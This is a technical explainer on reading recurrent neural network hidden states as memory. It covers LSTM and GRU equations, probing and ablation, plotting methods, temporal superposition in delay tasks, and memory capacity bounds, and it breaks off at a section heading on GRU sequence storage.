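# Reading the hidden states of recurrent neural networks as memory

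## What a hidden state is and how it is plotted

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence, the characters of a file or a series of measurements. Engineers have used RNNs to build systems for translation, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. After each element, the network updates a vector of numbers called its hidden state, which is all it carries over to the next element. The state's contents come from training rather than design. Training adjusts the network's weights (its learned numbers) until the outputs are good, and the state ends up holding whatever information helped. Finding out what information from earlier elements a trained network has kept therefore requires examining the state, and a common way to do this is to plot its numbers against time.

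Plotting hidden states is about as old as recurrent networks. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted the hidden units of a network trained on an artificial language and found that they corresponded to grammatical relations such as agreement.

### The update

The general form, as Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write it, is

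$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, encoded as numbers, and $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous step. The function $f$ is nonlinear and stays the same at every step. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is called a unit, and its value at a given step is its activation. A separate part of the network, the readout, turns the state into an output. In a network that predicts the next character of a text, the readout can be a single matrix that converts $h_t$ into one score per possible character.

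Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, compare three common choices of $f$. The plainest is the tanh network:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

$W_x$ and $W_h$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Each unit of the new state is therefore a squashed weighted sum of the current input and all the old units. The equation does not reserve any unit for a particular past input.

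Nor does anything protect an old value. Take one unit that feeds only itself, with weight 0.9. Each step shrinks the effect of an early input by at least that factor, so after 50 steps about half a percent of it is left. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed the same repeated multiplication in the error signals that train the network, which run backwards through the steps, and showed that these signals tend either to vanish or to blow up. Their remedy was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. In its modern form the calculation runs:

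$$i_t = \sigma(W_i [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The first three lines calculate gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other quantities. The fourth line calculates a candidate for addition to the cell state, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added. The forget gate $f_t$ (unrelated to the general $f$ above) sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$, which the readout and the next step's gates use. Each coordinate of the cell state is called a cell. A cell keeps its exact value while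 its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0.

The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate, so a cell could only add to its contents. Even so, the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000 so that the network could clear a cell's contents when they were no longer useful.

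Cho and colleagues wanted something cheaper to compute, and their design, now known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU, drops the separate cell state and makes do with two gates:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r [x_t, h_{t-1}])$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z [x_t, h_{t-1}])$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_g (r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state goes into the new candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate $z_t$ then sets how far each unit moves from its old value towards the candidate. In Karpathy and colleagues' convention, used here, a high $z_t$ means overwriting the old value, whereas in Cho and colleagues' equations it means keeping it. To interpret a plot of update gates, one must therefore know which convention the code follows.

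### A memory, but not a transcript

Writing the update out for three steps gives

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

and the same substitution works for any number of steps. The state at step $t$ is one function of the starting state and the entire input so far, as the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) puts it when it unfolds the recurrence. Changing the first word of a sentence can change the state at the last word even though every word in between is the same, and that dependence is the sense in which the state is a memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber call it short-term memory, as opposed to the long-term memory in the weights, which change slowly during training and then stay fixed while the network runs.

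A hidden state has limited capacity because its size stays fixed as the sequence grows. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks with up to 512 units per layer on *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters and an alphabet of 87. If each of 512 values is stored in 32 bits, the vector holds 16,384 bits. One character out of 87 takes about 6.4 bits, so even a perfect encoding could hold only about 2,500 arbitrary characters. Real networks fall far short of that limit. Beyond a certain length, some different histories must therefore produce the same state, and the network cannot distinguish them at any later step.

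A transcript, by contrast, keeps each item in its own place, so a reader can look up the fifth word without affecting the sixth. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is closer to a transcript because it keeps a separate record for each earlier piece of text and looks back over those records. An RNN has no separate place for the fifth word, and whatever remains of that word has passed through every later update and mixed with every later word. Training also doesn't push the network to keep information the task doesn't require. A network trained to judge whether a review is favourable can lose the name of the film without doing worse at the task.

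### Three questions about a state

Saying that a network "remembers" a word can mean at least three things. The hidden state may merely contain information about the word, it may hold that information in a particular form, or the network may use the information, so that its output would change if the information were missing. It is easy to present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

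For presence, the standard tool is a probe, a separate model trained to predict some property from the hidden state. A researcher runs the network on many sentences, saves the states, labels each with the property (did the sentence contain a negative word?), trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

which is a weighted sum of units followed by a simple conversion $g$ into a prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, take high accuracy to mean that the property is decodable from the state. There is a catch in both directions. A flexible probe can do well on its own strength, so Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task: give the inputs random labels, train the same probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the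 accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real property and 90% on nonsense, the 95% is mostly a fact about the probe. And a low score may only mean that the probe was too weak.

In a linear encoding, each item has its own direction in the hidden state, and a weighted sum of units recovers it. An encoding is nonlinear if no weighted sum can do this. For example, if one unit holds an earlier bit, 0 or 1, and a second unit holds another, each bit is linearly encoded. But whether the two bits differ is not, because the state is (0,1) or (1,0) when they do and (0,0) or (1,1) when they don't, and no weighted sum with a cut-off separates the first pair of states from the second. A probe with a nonlinear layer could easily separate them, but it would then be unclear whether the state stored the fact that the bits differ or only the two bits from which the probe computed it. Barez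 and colleagues raise this ambiguity for nonlinear probes in general, and it is a reason to try the simplest probe first.

An accuracy score does not capture how the values in a hidden state change over time, which is part of the form a memory takes. A unit's value might jump and hold, fade, or count upwards. Plots show which units change, when, and in what shape.

Neither a probe nor a plot settles use. A state can contain leftovers that no later computation touches. To find out, a researcher has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to the state during a run, and watch the output. The bluntest kind is ablation, which removes a unit or a direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. A direction $w$ found by a linear probe can go too, by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

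$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Instead of deleting values, one can replace them with the corresponding values from a run on a different input, which tests whether those are enough to push the output the other way. If the output shifts as predicted, the network was using the values that changed. If the output doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, as Barez and colleagues note, because the state may also hold the same information elsewhere.

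In an LSTM, setting a unit of $h_t$ to zero does not change the matching cell of $c_t$, so the output gate can reveal the old value again at the next step. An ablation meant to erase a memory therefore has to change the cell state.

### Plotting one sentence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained small networks with 60 units to judge the sentiment of phrases and examined them on sentences such as "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". That sentence has nine words, so one run produces a table of 60 rows and nine columns, or 540 numbers. Every common plot is a view of that table.

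The simplest plot is a line trace, which shows the activations in one row, with the words along the horizontal axis. A unit that jumped at "hate" and stayed up until "interesting" would be a candidate for storing the negative word, while one that jumped at "though" and dropped straight back would look more like a reaction to that word than a memory of it. The person plotting has to choose which units to draw, since sixty lines at once are hard to read. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool for making this choice. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, so changing the threshold changes the selection. The tool then searches a large body of text for other passages with a similar pattern. Anything those passages have in common is a first guess at what the units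 hold.

A heat map shows the entire table at once, with units as rows, words as columns, and a colour for each activation. Li and colleagues drew one for each of two sentences with clauses joined by "though", one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring", and added a row for the difference between them at each word. Many units stayed near zero throughout, and the sentences differed in only a few. The difference faded as the last words came in, which they took as a sign that the stronger clause dominates the weaker one, though two sentences are weak evidence for this. The colour scale is the most important choice in drawing a heat map. If all units share one scale, a single unit with a wide range makes variation in the others hard to see, but if each has its own, a unit that barely changes appears to vary as much as the rest. The order of the rows is also a choice, though it has no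 meaning for the network.

Heat maps are still in common use. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) includes a heat map of 64 LSTM units over the course of a simulated load on a material. The paper separates persistent units, which it says encode accumulated plastic (permanent) deformation, from transient units that respond to changes in the load. The map shows averages over the whole test set, which reduces noise but would make a unit look flat if it rose in half of the simulations and fell in the other half. The map can show that a unit's activity persists, but checking whether the unit encodes plastic deformation requires comparing its activity with the deformation itself.

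A third option, suited to longer texts, is to print the text and colour each character or word by the activation of one unit. Karpathy and colleagues did this with tanh of a cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The reader can follow the unit's activation alongside the text, even over whole paragraphs. However, each picture shows only one unit, and someone has chosen both the unit, probably from hundreds, and the passage. A striking example therefore shows that such a unit exists, but not how typical it is.

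The last view, the projection plot, shows the whole state instead of single units. Each column of the table is the state after one word, which is a point in a space of 60 dimensions. A projection method reduces the 60 dimensions to two or three, and a line through the nine points in order shows the path of the state through the sentence. Elman did this in 1991 with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the points vary most. A popular alternative is t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. A two-dimensional plot can keep most of the movement if the path lies largely in a subspace of few dimensions, as *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports for trained text classifiers. Making the plot requires choosing the method, the number of axes, and whether to fit them to the states from this sentence alone or from thousands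 of others.

For an LSTM, each of the four plots can show either the hidden state or the cell state. Suppose a cell holds the value 2 for the whole sentence, while its output gate stays at 0.05 until the last word and then opens to 0.95. The hidden unit's trace stays near 0.05 and jumps to 0.92 at the end, which looks as if the last word caused something new, even though the cell state never changed. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with. The hidden state is still the right one to plot to see what the readout receives.

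### Explaining a network after training

All of this is post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a model after training without changing how it was built. Lipton (2016) did much to popularise the term in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where he complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He divided the meanings into transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" Visualisation is one of his examples of post-hoc explanation.

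An RNN shows why the division is needed. Its equations fit on half a page, and a person could work through every step of a small enough network by hand, which is one of Lipton's tests of transparency. Another is that each part should have an intuitive explanation. The same network may fail this test completely, because the equations specify how to compute unit 17's value but not what the value represents. Post-hoc methods try to find that meaning. Lipton considers them convenient because they can be applied to an opaque model as it stands, with no loss of predictive performance.

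The alternative is to build a model that is readable from the start. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this, mostly for transformers. In one, training forces nearly all the weights to exactly zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others and the paths through the network become short enough to follow. In another, the model has to route its computation through concepts that people specified in advance. Both tend to reduce accuracy, and the second cannot reveal anything its designers did not think of.

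*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that post-hoc methods have rarely produced explanations that are consistently faithful to the model, and it counts probing among the methods that deserve suspicion. Lipton had already warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, and he asked anyone offering one to set a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. For a hidden state, an obvious way to get that evidence is to change the state and check the output. If a plot suggests that a unit holds the word "hate", then changing that unit halfway through the sentence should change the predicted verdict on the film.

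## Networks that repeat an input after a delay

A recurrent network with a single unit is small enough to work through by hand, and it already shows why reading past inputs off a state is difficult. Take

$$h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + 2x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

and feed it three inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the second and third inputs are 0, changing the first from 0 to 1 moves the final state $h_3$ from 0 to 0.633. If the second and third inputs are both 1, the same change moves $h_3$ from 0.9947 to 0.9950, a difference of about 0.0003. The later inputs have pushed the unit onto the flat part of the tanh curve, where it hardly responds to anything. Without the tanh, $h_3$ would be $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, and changing the first input would move it by 2 in both cases.

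The table lists all eight input sequences in order of the state they lead to.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.633 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.759 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.992 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9947 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9950 |

No two sequences end in the same state, so a decoder with enough decimal places could recover all three inputs. The last input is 1 exactly when $h_3$ is above 0.9, so a single cut-off recovers it. But the first input alternates between 0 and 1 down the table, so no single cut-off on $h_3$ recovers it and a linear probe would miss it. Removing the tanh doesn't help, because then (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) all end at 2 and the order of the inputs can't be recovered. Some trained networks store order by size, roughly as this unit does, but a network with several units can instead give each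 input its own direction.

### Directions that change with age

Directions are easiest to follow in a network with no nonlinearity at all. A linear network updates its state by $h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$, and if it starts from zero, repeated substitution gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s}$$

Here $s$ is an input's age, the number of steps since it arrived. Each past input adds its own term to the state, and unlike in the tanh unit, the size of that term does not depend on the other inputs. The term's direction depends on the input's age. If each input is a single number, the term for an input of age $s$ lies along the vector $w_s = W_h^{\,s} W_x$, and one step later it lies along $w_{s+1}$.

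The simplest case is a delay line with two units:

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_t = \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ x_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The first unit holds the newest input and the second holds the one before it. At the next step, each value moves down one unit and the oldest drops out.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed linear networks that add a sequence of symbols into one vector. Each symbol, say a letter, has a random code vector, and at each step the recurrent matrix transforms the state without changing its length. To find the letter from $K$ steps ago, one applies the inverse of the matrix $K$ times and picks the letter whose code vector best matches the result. The other letters in the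 sum add a small random error, called crosstalk, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly but not exactly at right angles. With the best settings, such a network holds about half a bit per unit, so 10,000 units could hold roughly as much information as 1,000 random letters. Each delay needs a different decoder, so a probe trained to find the letter from three steps ago would fail on the letter from five steps ago, even though the state may hold both equally well.

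Nor do the units of a linear network have a fixed meaning. Replace the state $h$ by $g = Mh$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, and adjust the weights to match:

$$g_t = (M W_h M^{-1})\, g_{t-1} + (M W_x)\, x_t, \qquad \hat{y}_t = (W_y^\top M^{-1})\, g_t$$

Here $W_y$ holds the readout weights. The result is another linear network, and it produces the same output as the original for every input sequence. Choosing

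$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the delay line into a network whose units hold $x_t + x_{t-1}$ and $x_t - x_{t-1}$. Activation traces of the original would suggest one unit for the present and one for the past. Traces of the new network would suggest a unit that smooths the input and another that detects change. Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference between them has no effect on what the network does.

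Each new unit responds to both inputs, but the inputs' directions, (1,1) and (1,−1), are still at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about networks in general in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, so they define superposition by overlapping directions rather than by units with mixed responses. The change of basis does not affect the accuracy of a linear probe because, as Ramachandran and Massar (2026) note in *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems*, the weights of a linear readout can absorb any invertible transformation.

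A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes most of this freedom. The substitution works only if applying the nonlinearity and $M$ in either order gives the same result. For tanh, this means $M$ can only reorder the units and flip their signs. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $M$ can only reorder the units and rescale each by a positive factor. Mixing units would now change what the network computes, so a plot of a single unit is at least well defined. The unit may still not mean anything simple, as the one-unit network above shows.

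### Two units and more than two memories

In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a network has to remember more inputs than it has units. They trained networks on the $k$-delay task, in which the correct output at each step is the input from $k$ steps earlier, $y_t = x_{t-k}$, or zero during the first $k$ steps. The inputs were independent, and each was either zero or, with probability $p$, a random number between 0 and 1. Most of the networks had two units, so that their states could be plotted in two dimensions.

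At every step, such a network needs the $k+1$ most recent inputs, those of age 0 to $k$. It outputs the one of age $k$ now and the rest later. When $k$ is 2 or more, the inputs outnumber the hidden state's two dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition, to distinguish it from spatial superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of a single input than it has dimensions.

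Overlapping directions can cause two kinds of error. Projection interference occurs when the readout picks up an input of the wrong age. Suppose the readout vector $w_y$ is (1,0) and an input of age 1 lies along (0.5, 0.8). If that input is 1 and the others are 0, the output is 0.5 when it should be 0. Composition interference occurs when several inputs add up to a state that looks like the state produced by a different input. If inputs of age 0, 1 and 2 lie along (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), then two inputs of 1 at ages 0 and 1 produce the same state as a single input of 1 at age 2. A better readout might fix projection interference, but no readout can fix composition interference, because the states are identical.

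For linear networks the expected error can be written out in full. Let $q_s = w_y^\top w_s$ be the strength with which an input of age $s$ appears in the output. At any step after the first $k$, the expected squared error is

$$p\nu (q_k - 1)^2 \;+\; p\nu \sum_{s \neq k} q_s^2 \;-\; 2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq k} q_s \;+\; p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq s'} q_s q_{s'}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the nonzero inputs and $\nu$ is the mean of their squares. The leading term is smallest when the due input comes out at full strength. The next is the cost of projection interference. The term with the minus sign is a mean correction: since the inputs are positive on average and the network has no constant offset, a little leakage from the wrong ages helps to get the average output right. The last term covers composition interference, and it is lower when inputs that arrive close together cancel in the output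 than when they reinforce each other. Both of the terms with $p^2$ become negligible when inputs are rare, because two are then seldom in the state at once.

The ideal would be $q_k = 1$ and zero for every other age. Two linear units cannot achieve this for a delay of two steps or more. For any 2×2 matrix $W_h$ with trace $\tau$ and determinant $\delta$,

$$q_{s+2} = \tau\, q_{s+1} - \delta\, q_s$$

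so if $q_0$ and $q_1$ are zero, every later $q_s$ is zero as well and the network outputs nothing. Some interference is the price of any output at all.

### Spirals and the space a ReLU leaves free

Sharma and colleagues plotted the vectors $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ as arrows in the plane to see how trained networks balance this trade-off. The arrow $w_s$ is also the state that the linear network would reach $s$ steps after a single input of 1 followed by zeros, so the drawing is like a projection plot that loses no information.

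In linear networks the arrows form a spiral. Each step rotates and shrinks every stored input, so inputs rotate past the readout direction and fade into the origin. When a network was trained on a delay of three steps, all its arrows first lined up with the readout, then fanned out in order of age. Fanning out raised projection interference but reduced the other errors by more. Partway through training, the eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix were 0.68 ± 0.37i, so in suitable coordinates each step turned the state by about 29 degrees and shrank it by almost a quarter. Sharma and colleagues proved that, except for a vanishingly small set of weights, a linear network's stored inputs must fade if its average error is to stay finite on ever longer sequences. They have strong numerical evidence for the rotation, but no proof. They searched a grid of values for the trace and determinant at two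 delays and three levels of sparsity, and the best network produced a shrinking spiral every time.

If the readout includes a ReLU, its output cannot be negative, so any arrow that points away from the readout contributes nothing to it. A network can use that half of the plane to store inputs that are not yet due, without projection interference. Sharma and colleagues trained networks with a linear update and a ReLU readout, a combination related to the linear updates in some current language models, and found that the best arrangement depends on how often inputs arrive.

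When inputs are frequent, storing them in the free half-plane is risky because they can cancel the input that is due. If the due input contributes 0.5 to the sum that reaches the readout and a stored one contributes −0.8, the sum is −0.3, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the due input is lost. The best networks in this regime kept the spiral of the linear case, with the arrows for the $k+1$ needed inputs spread over roughly 90 degrees. When inputs are rare, cancellation hardly ever happens, and the arrows spread over about 270 degrees, going the long way round through the free half-plane to the readout. For a delay of seven steps, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of 200 levels of sparsity and averaged the best 50 at each level. As sparsity increased, the angle jumped instead of rising gradually.

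For a delay of three steps and inputs that are zero 99% of the time, the best network rotated the state by almost exactly 90 degrees at each step and shrank it to 0.43 of its length. Four steps make a full turn, so an input from seven steps ago lies along the same direction as one from three steps ago, at $0.43^4$, or about 3%, of its size. The network therefore repeats each input faintly four steps after the correct output. A linear update can shrink this echo but can't remove it.

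Networks that also apply a ReLU in the update can erase an old input. Their update is $h_t = W_x x_t + W_h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$, so if the old input's contribution makes both units negative, the ReLU sets them to zero at the next step. The best of these networks kept all the inputs that were not yet due in the free half-plane, output only the one that was due, and then erased it. The arrows often lay in the quadrant where both units are positive, which fits the earlier point that elementwise nonlinearities make the unit axes special. However, the arrows here describe the state exactly only when a single nonzero input is present. With two or more, the contributions no longer add, and one direction per age is an approximation that gets worse as inputs become more frequent.

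Inputs stored for later use can also make ablation results misleading. If someone deleted the direction holding one of these inputs and checked only the current output, the output would not change when the state held few inputs. The direction would seem unused, although the network needs it a few steps later. An ablation in a recurrent network therefore has to be followed until the step when the network should use the stored input.

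### How often trained networks look like this

The published plots show the best network out of many, typically 100 or more. Sharma and colleagues also counted how many of 1,000 networks per setting met a rough numerical test for the expected arrangement. Depending on delay and sparsity, 11–31% of linear networks passed, as did 21–54% of those with a ReLU only in the readout and 8–31% of those with a ReLU in the update too. They attribute the low rates to the difficulty of training with two units, which is plausible. The spiral and the free half-plane describe good solutions, but most networks in these experiments learned other arrangements.

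With no delay, a network with two ReLU units represented five kinds of input, of slightly different importance, as a pentagon. It kept three of them at a delay of one step, two at two steps, and only the most important at three steps. Each input was either kept for the whole delay or not kept at all, because storing an input has no benefit if it is lost before the network must output it.

Larger networks behaved similarly. With ten kinds of input and a delay of two steps, a network has 30 things to hold, and one with ten units held them with almost no interference. Sharma and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks with 100 units on 75 kinds of input. In all of them, the directions of inputs not yet due, or no longer due, pointed away from the readouts on average, and the most accurate networks also output the due inputs at the right time. The average is weak evidence about individual directions,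 since many could point the wrong way without changing its sign. Some of these networks never learned to output the due inputs properly. Sharma and colleagues suspect this happened because ReLU blocks the training signal for negative values. When they used a version of ReLU that lets negative values through at a reduced size, no network failed by this measure.

The spiral also depends on a fixed delay. When the delay was random and a cue signaled when to start repeating, the arrows often lay along a shrinking line instead, and their length partly encoded age. Sharma and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two units are too few to solve the random-delay task perfectly.

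### How much a state can recall

Storing 30 things in ten units may seem to break an older rule. Jaeger defined the memory capacity of a network in 2002 for echo state networks, recurrent networks with fixed, usually random, recurrent weights and a trained linear readout. As *OpenPRC* (2026) restates it, for each delay $k$ one trains the best weighted sum of units to reproduce the input from $k$ steps ago, takes the squared correlation with the true input, and adds up the results:

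$$MC = \sum_{k} r^2\big(x_{t-k},\, \hat{y}_k(t)\big) \;\le\; N$$

A squared correlation of 1 means perfect recall, so a network of $N$ units can recall at most $N$ inputs perfectly, or more than $N$ partially. This bound holds when the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the readout is linear.

In a linear network, the age directions $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_{N-1}$ determine the capacity exactly. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* cites proofs that the capacity equals the rank of the Kalman controllability matrix, whose columns are these directions. If they are linearly independent, the capacity is $N$. Many published measurements on linear networks are lower than this theoretical value, partly because of limited numerical precision, since very old inputs survive only as very small numbers.

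Distinguishing linear decoders from ReLU decoders resolves the conflict with superposition. Suppose one unit holds $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent positive inputs that are usually zero. ReLU of the unit gives $a$ and ReLU of its negative gives $b$, with errors only when both are present. Shi and colleagues analyze this case of two features in one dimension and find that, as the features become rarer, the ReLU decoder approaches perfect recovery of both, while a linear decoder explains at most half the variance of each. The two halves add up to 1, Jaeger's bound for one unit.

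Jaeger's memory capacity counts only past inputs that can be recalled unchanged, so it misses information that a unit holds as the product of two past inputs or the square of one. Information processing capacity includes these cases. It uses a complete set of uncorrelated functions of the input history, including single past inputs, squares and products, and adds up how well a weighted sum of units reproduces each function. The total equals the number of linearly independent units, so it cannot exceed the number of units.

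Ramachandran and Massar give a short proof for systems without memory, and the same reasoning applies to recurrent networks. Treat each unit as a function of the inputs, that is, as a vector in a space of functions. The capacity for a target is then the squared cosine of the angle between the target and the subspace that the units span. If $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace and $y_l$ are the targets, the total is

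$$\sum_l \sum_{i=1}^{K} \langle e_i, y_l \rangle^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \|e_i\|^2 = K$$

because the targets form a complete set of axes and each $e_i$ has length 1.

A single unit is enough to see what this implies. Let two past inputs $a$ and $b$ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A unit that is +1 only when both are +1, and −1 otherwise, can be written as

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + a + b + ab)$$

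The unit has a capacity of ¼ for each of the constant, $a$, $b$ and the product of $a$ and $b$. A unit that copies $a$ has capacity 1 for $a$ and 0 for the other three. A unit that stores only whether the two inputs differ has capacity 1 for the product and 0 for the others. With a fixed number of units, computing nonlinear functions of past inputs leaves less capacity for recalling those inputs linearly. So when a linear probe fails to find an early word, the state may still hold that word, but only in combination with others.

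Experiments show this trade-off between linear memory and nonlinear computation. *Local information processing capacity* (2026) breaks total capacity down by unit in echo state networks of 120 units. With weak input, the units are almost linear and nearly alike. With stronger input, they recall less in linear form, compute more nonlinear functions, and differ more from one another. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) describes a physical device with four outputs. Its memory capacity was close to the maximum of 4 when it behaved linearly, and fell as it became more nonlinear.

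The total reaches the number of units only if the inputs are independent, the state eventually forgets its starting point, and there is no noise. Ramachandran and Massar prove that noise always lowers the total. In the echo state networks above, one total was 45.3 instead of 120, with the losses concentrated in highly nonlinear functions and long delays. Estimates from limited data, however, are biased upwards, and summing many of them can give a total above the theoretical maximum.

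Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, study the same limit by measuring how small changes to past inputs affect the state. They collect these sensitivities in a matrix with one row per unit, so its rank cannot exceed the number of units, whatever the nonlinearity. They tested standard networks of 200 units and networks of the same size whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of vectors. In both, a few directions dominated the sensitivity matrix, and its effective rank levelled off well below 200. As a remedy, they propose a long delay line with a nonlinearity, in which each input moves down through its own block of units. This network could repeat ten symbols after a gap of 250 steps, while the other two designs failed with states of the same size. But its state has to grow with the sequence, which brings it close to storing a copy of the inputs.

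### When neighbouring inputs are alike

The theory so far assumes independent inputs, but inputs in real sequences are rarely independent. Today's temperature, for example, resembles yesterday's. In *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026) analyzed how linear networks learn from such data when they give one output at the end of a sequence. Under their assumptions, the problem splits into independent parts, and a single number $b$ sets the memory in each part. An input that is $s$ steps old affects the output with a weight proportional to $b^s$. If $b$ is 0, the network uses only the latest input.

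Training from small weights builds positive memory exactly when

$$\frac{\text{correlation of the target with the previous input}}{\text{correlation of the target with the latest input}} \;>\; \text{correlation between the two inputs}$$

The latest input already carries some information about the one before, so a network benefits from memory only if the task requires more than that. In one set of simulations, the left-hand side of the condition was 0.6. There, $b$ settled at 0.6 with uncorrelated inputs and at 0.41 with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours. At a correlation of 0.6, the network developed a little memory during training and then lost it. At 0.9, $b$ ended at −0.5, so the network detected change by subtracting part of the previous input from the latest one. Neither the length of the sequence nor correlations over longer gaps changed the threshold. Fokam and colleagues derived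 the condition near $b = 0$ and used simulations to check that no value of $b$ far from 0 does better. The measured threshold also matched what networks learned on 19 real series, including finance, weather and brain recordings.

A single $b$ usually cannot reach zero error on correlated inputs. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the ideal weights on the latest inputs are in the proportions 1, 0.3, 0.18 and so on. The first ratio is 0.3 and every later ratio is 0.6, so no sequence of powers $1, b, b^2$ fits. The network needs a separate path that passes the latest input straight to the output, and Fokam and colleagues found that training creates one as soon as the network has a spare dimension.

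Correlated inputs also undermine probing, a common test for memory. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a state that contains only the latest input still predicts the previous one with a squared correlation of 0.81. A probe for the previous input would score well, and a plot of the state would follow that input closely, even though the network has forgotten it. Researchers have to compare the probe's score with what the current input alone can predict, or run the network on sequences in which they change the earlier input and keep the latest one the same.

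## A network that stores order by size

The delay networks in the previous section had to output one old input at each step. Repeating a whole sequence is harder, because the state has to hold both the items and their order. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs on this task and found that small networks store the order differently from large ones.

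Each sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a start marker, the network had to output the tokens in their original order, receiving each of its own outputs as the next input (autoregressive decoding). After training on a million sequences, networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones, up to 1,024 units, repeated practically all of them. Csordás and colleagues set out to read the state after the last token, from which the network has to produce the whole sequence.

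Csordás and colleagues started from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some features are directions, and the strong version is that all of them are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be excluded from the "some". One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, and they offer their small GRUs as one.

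### Swapping one position between two runs

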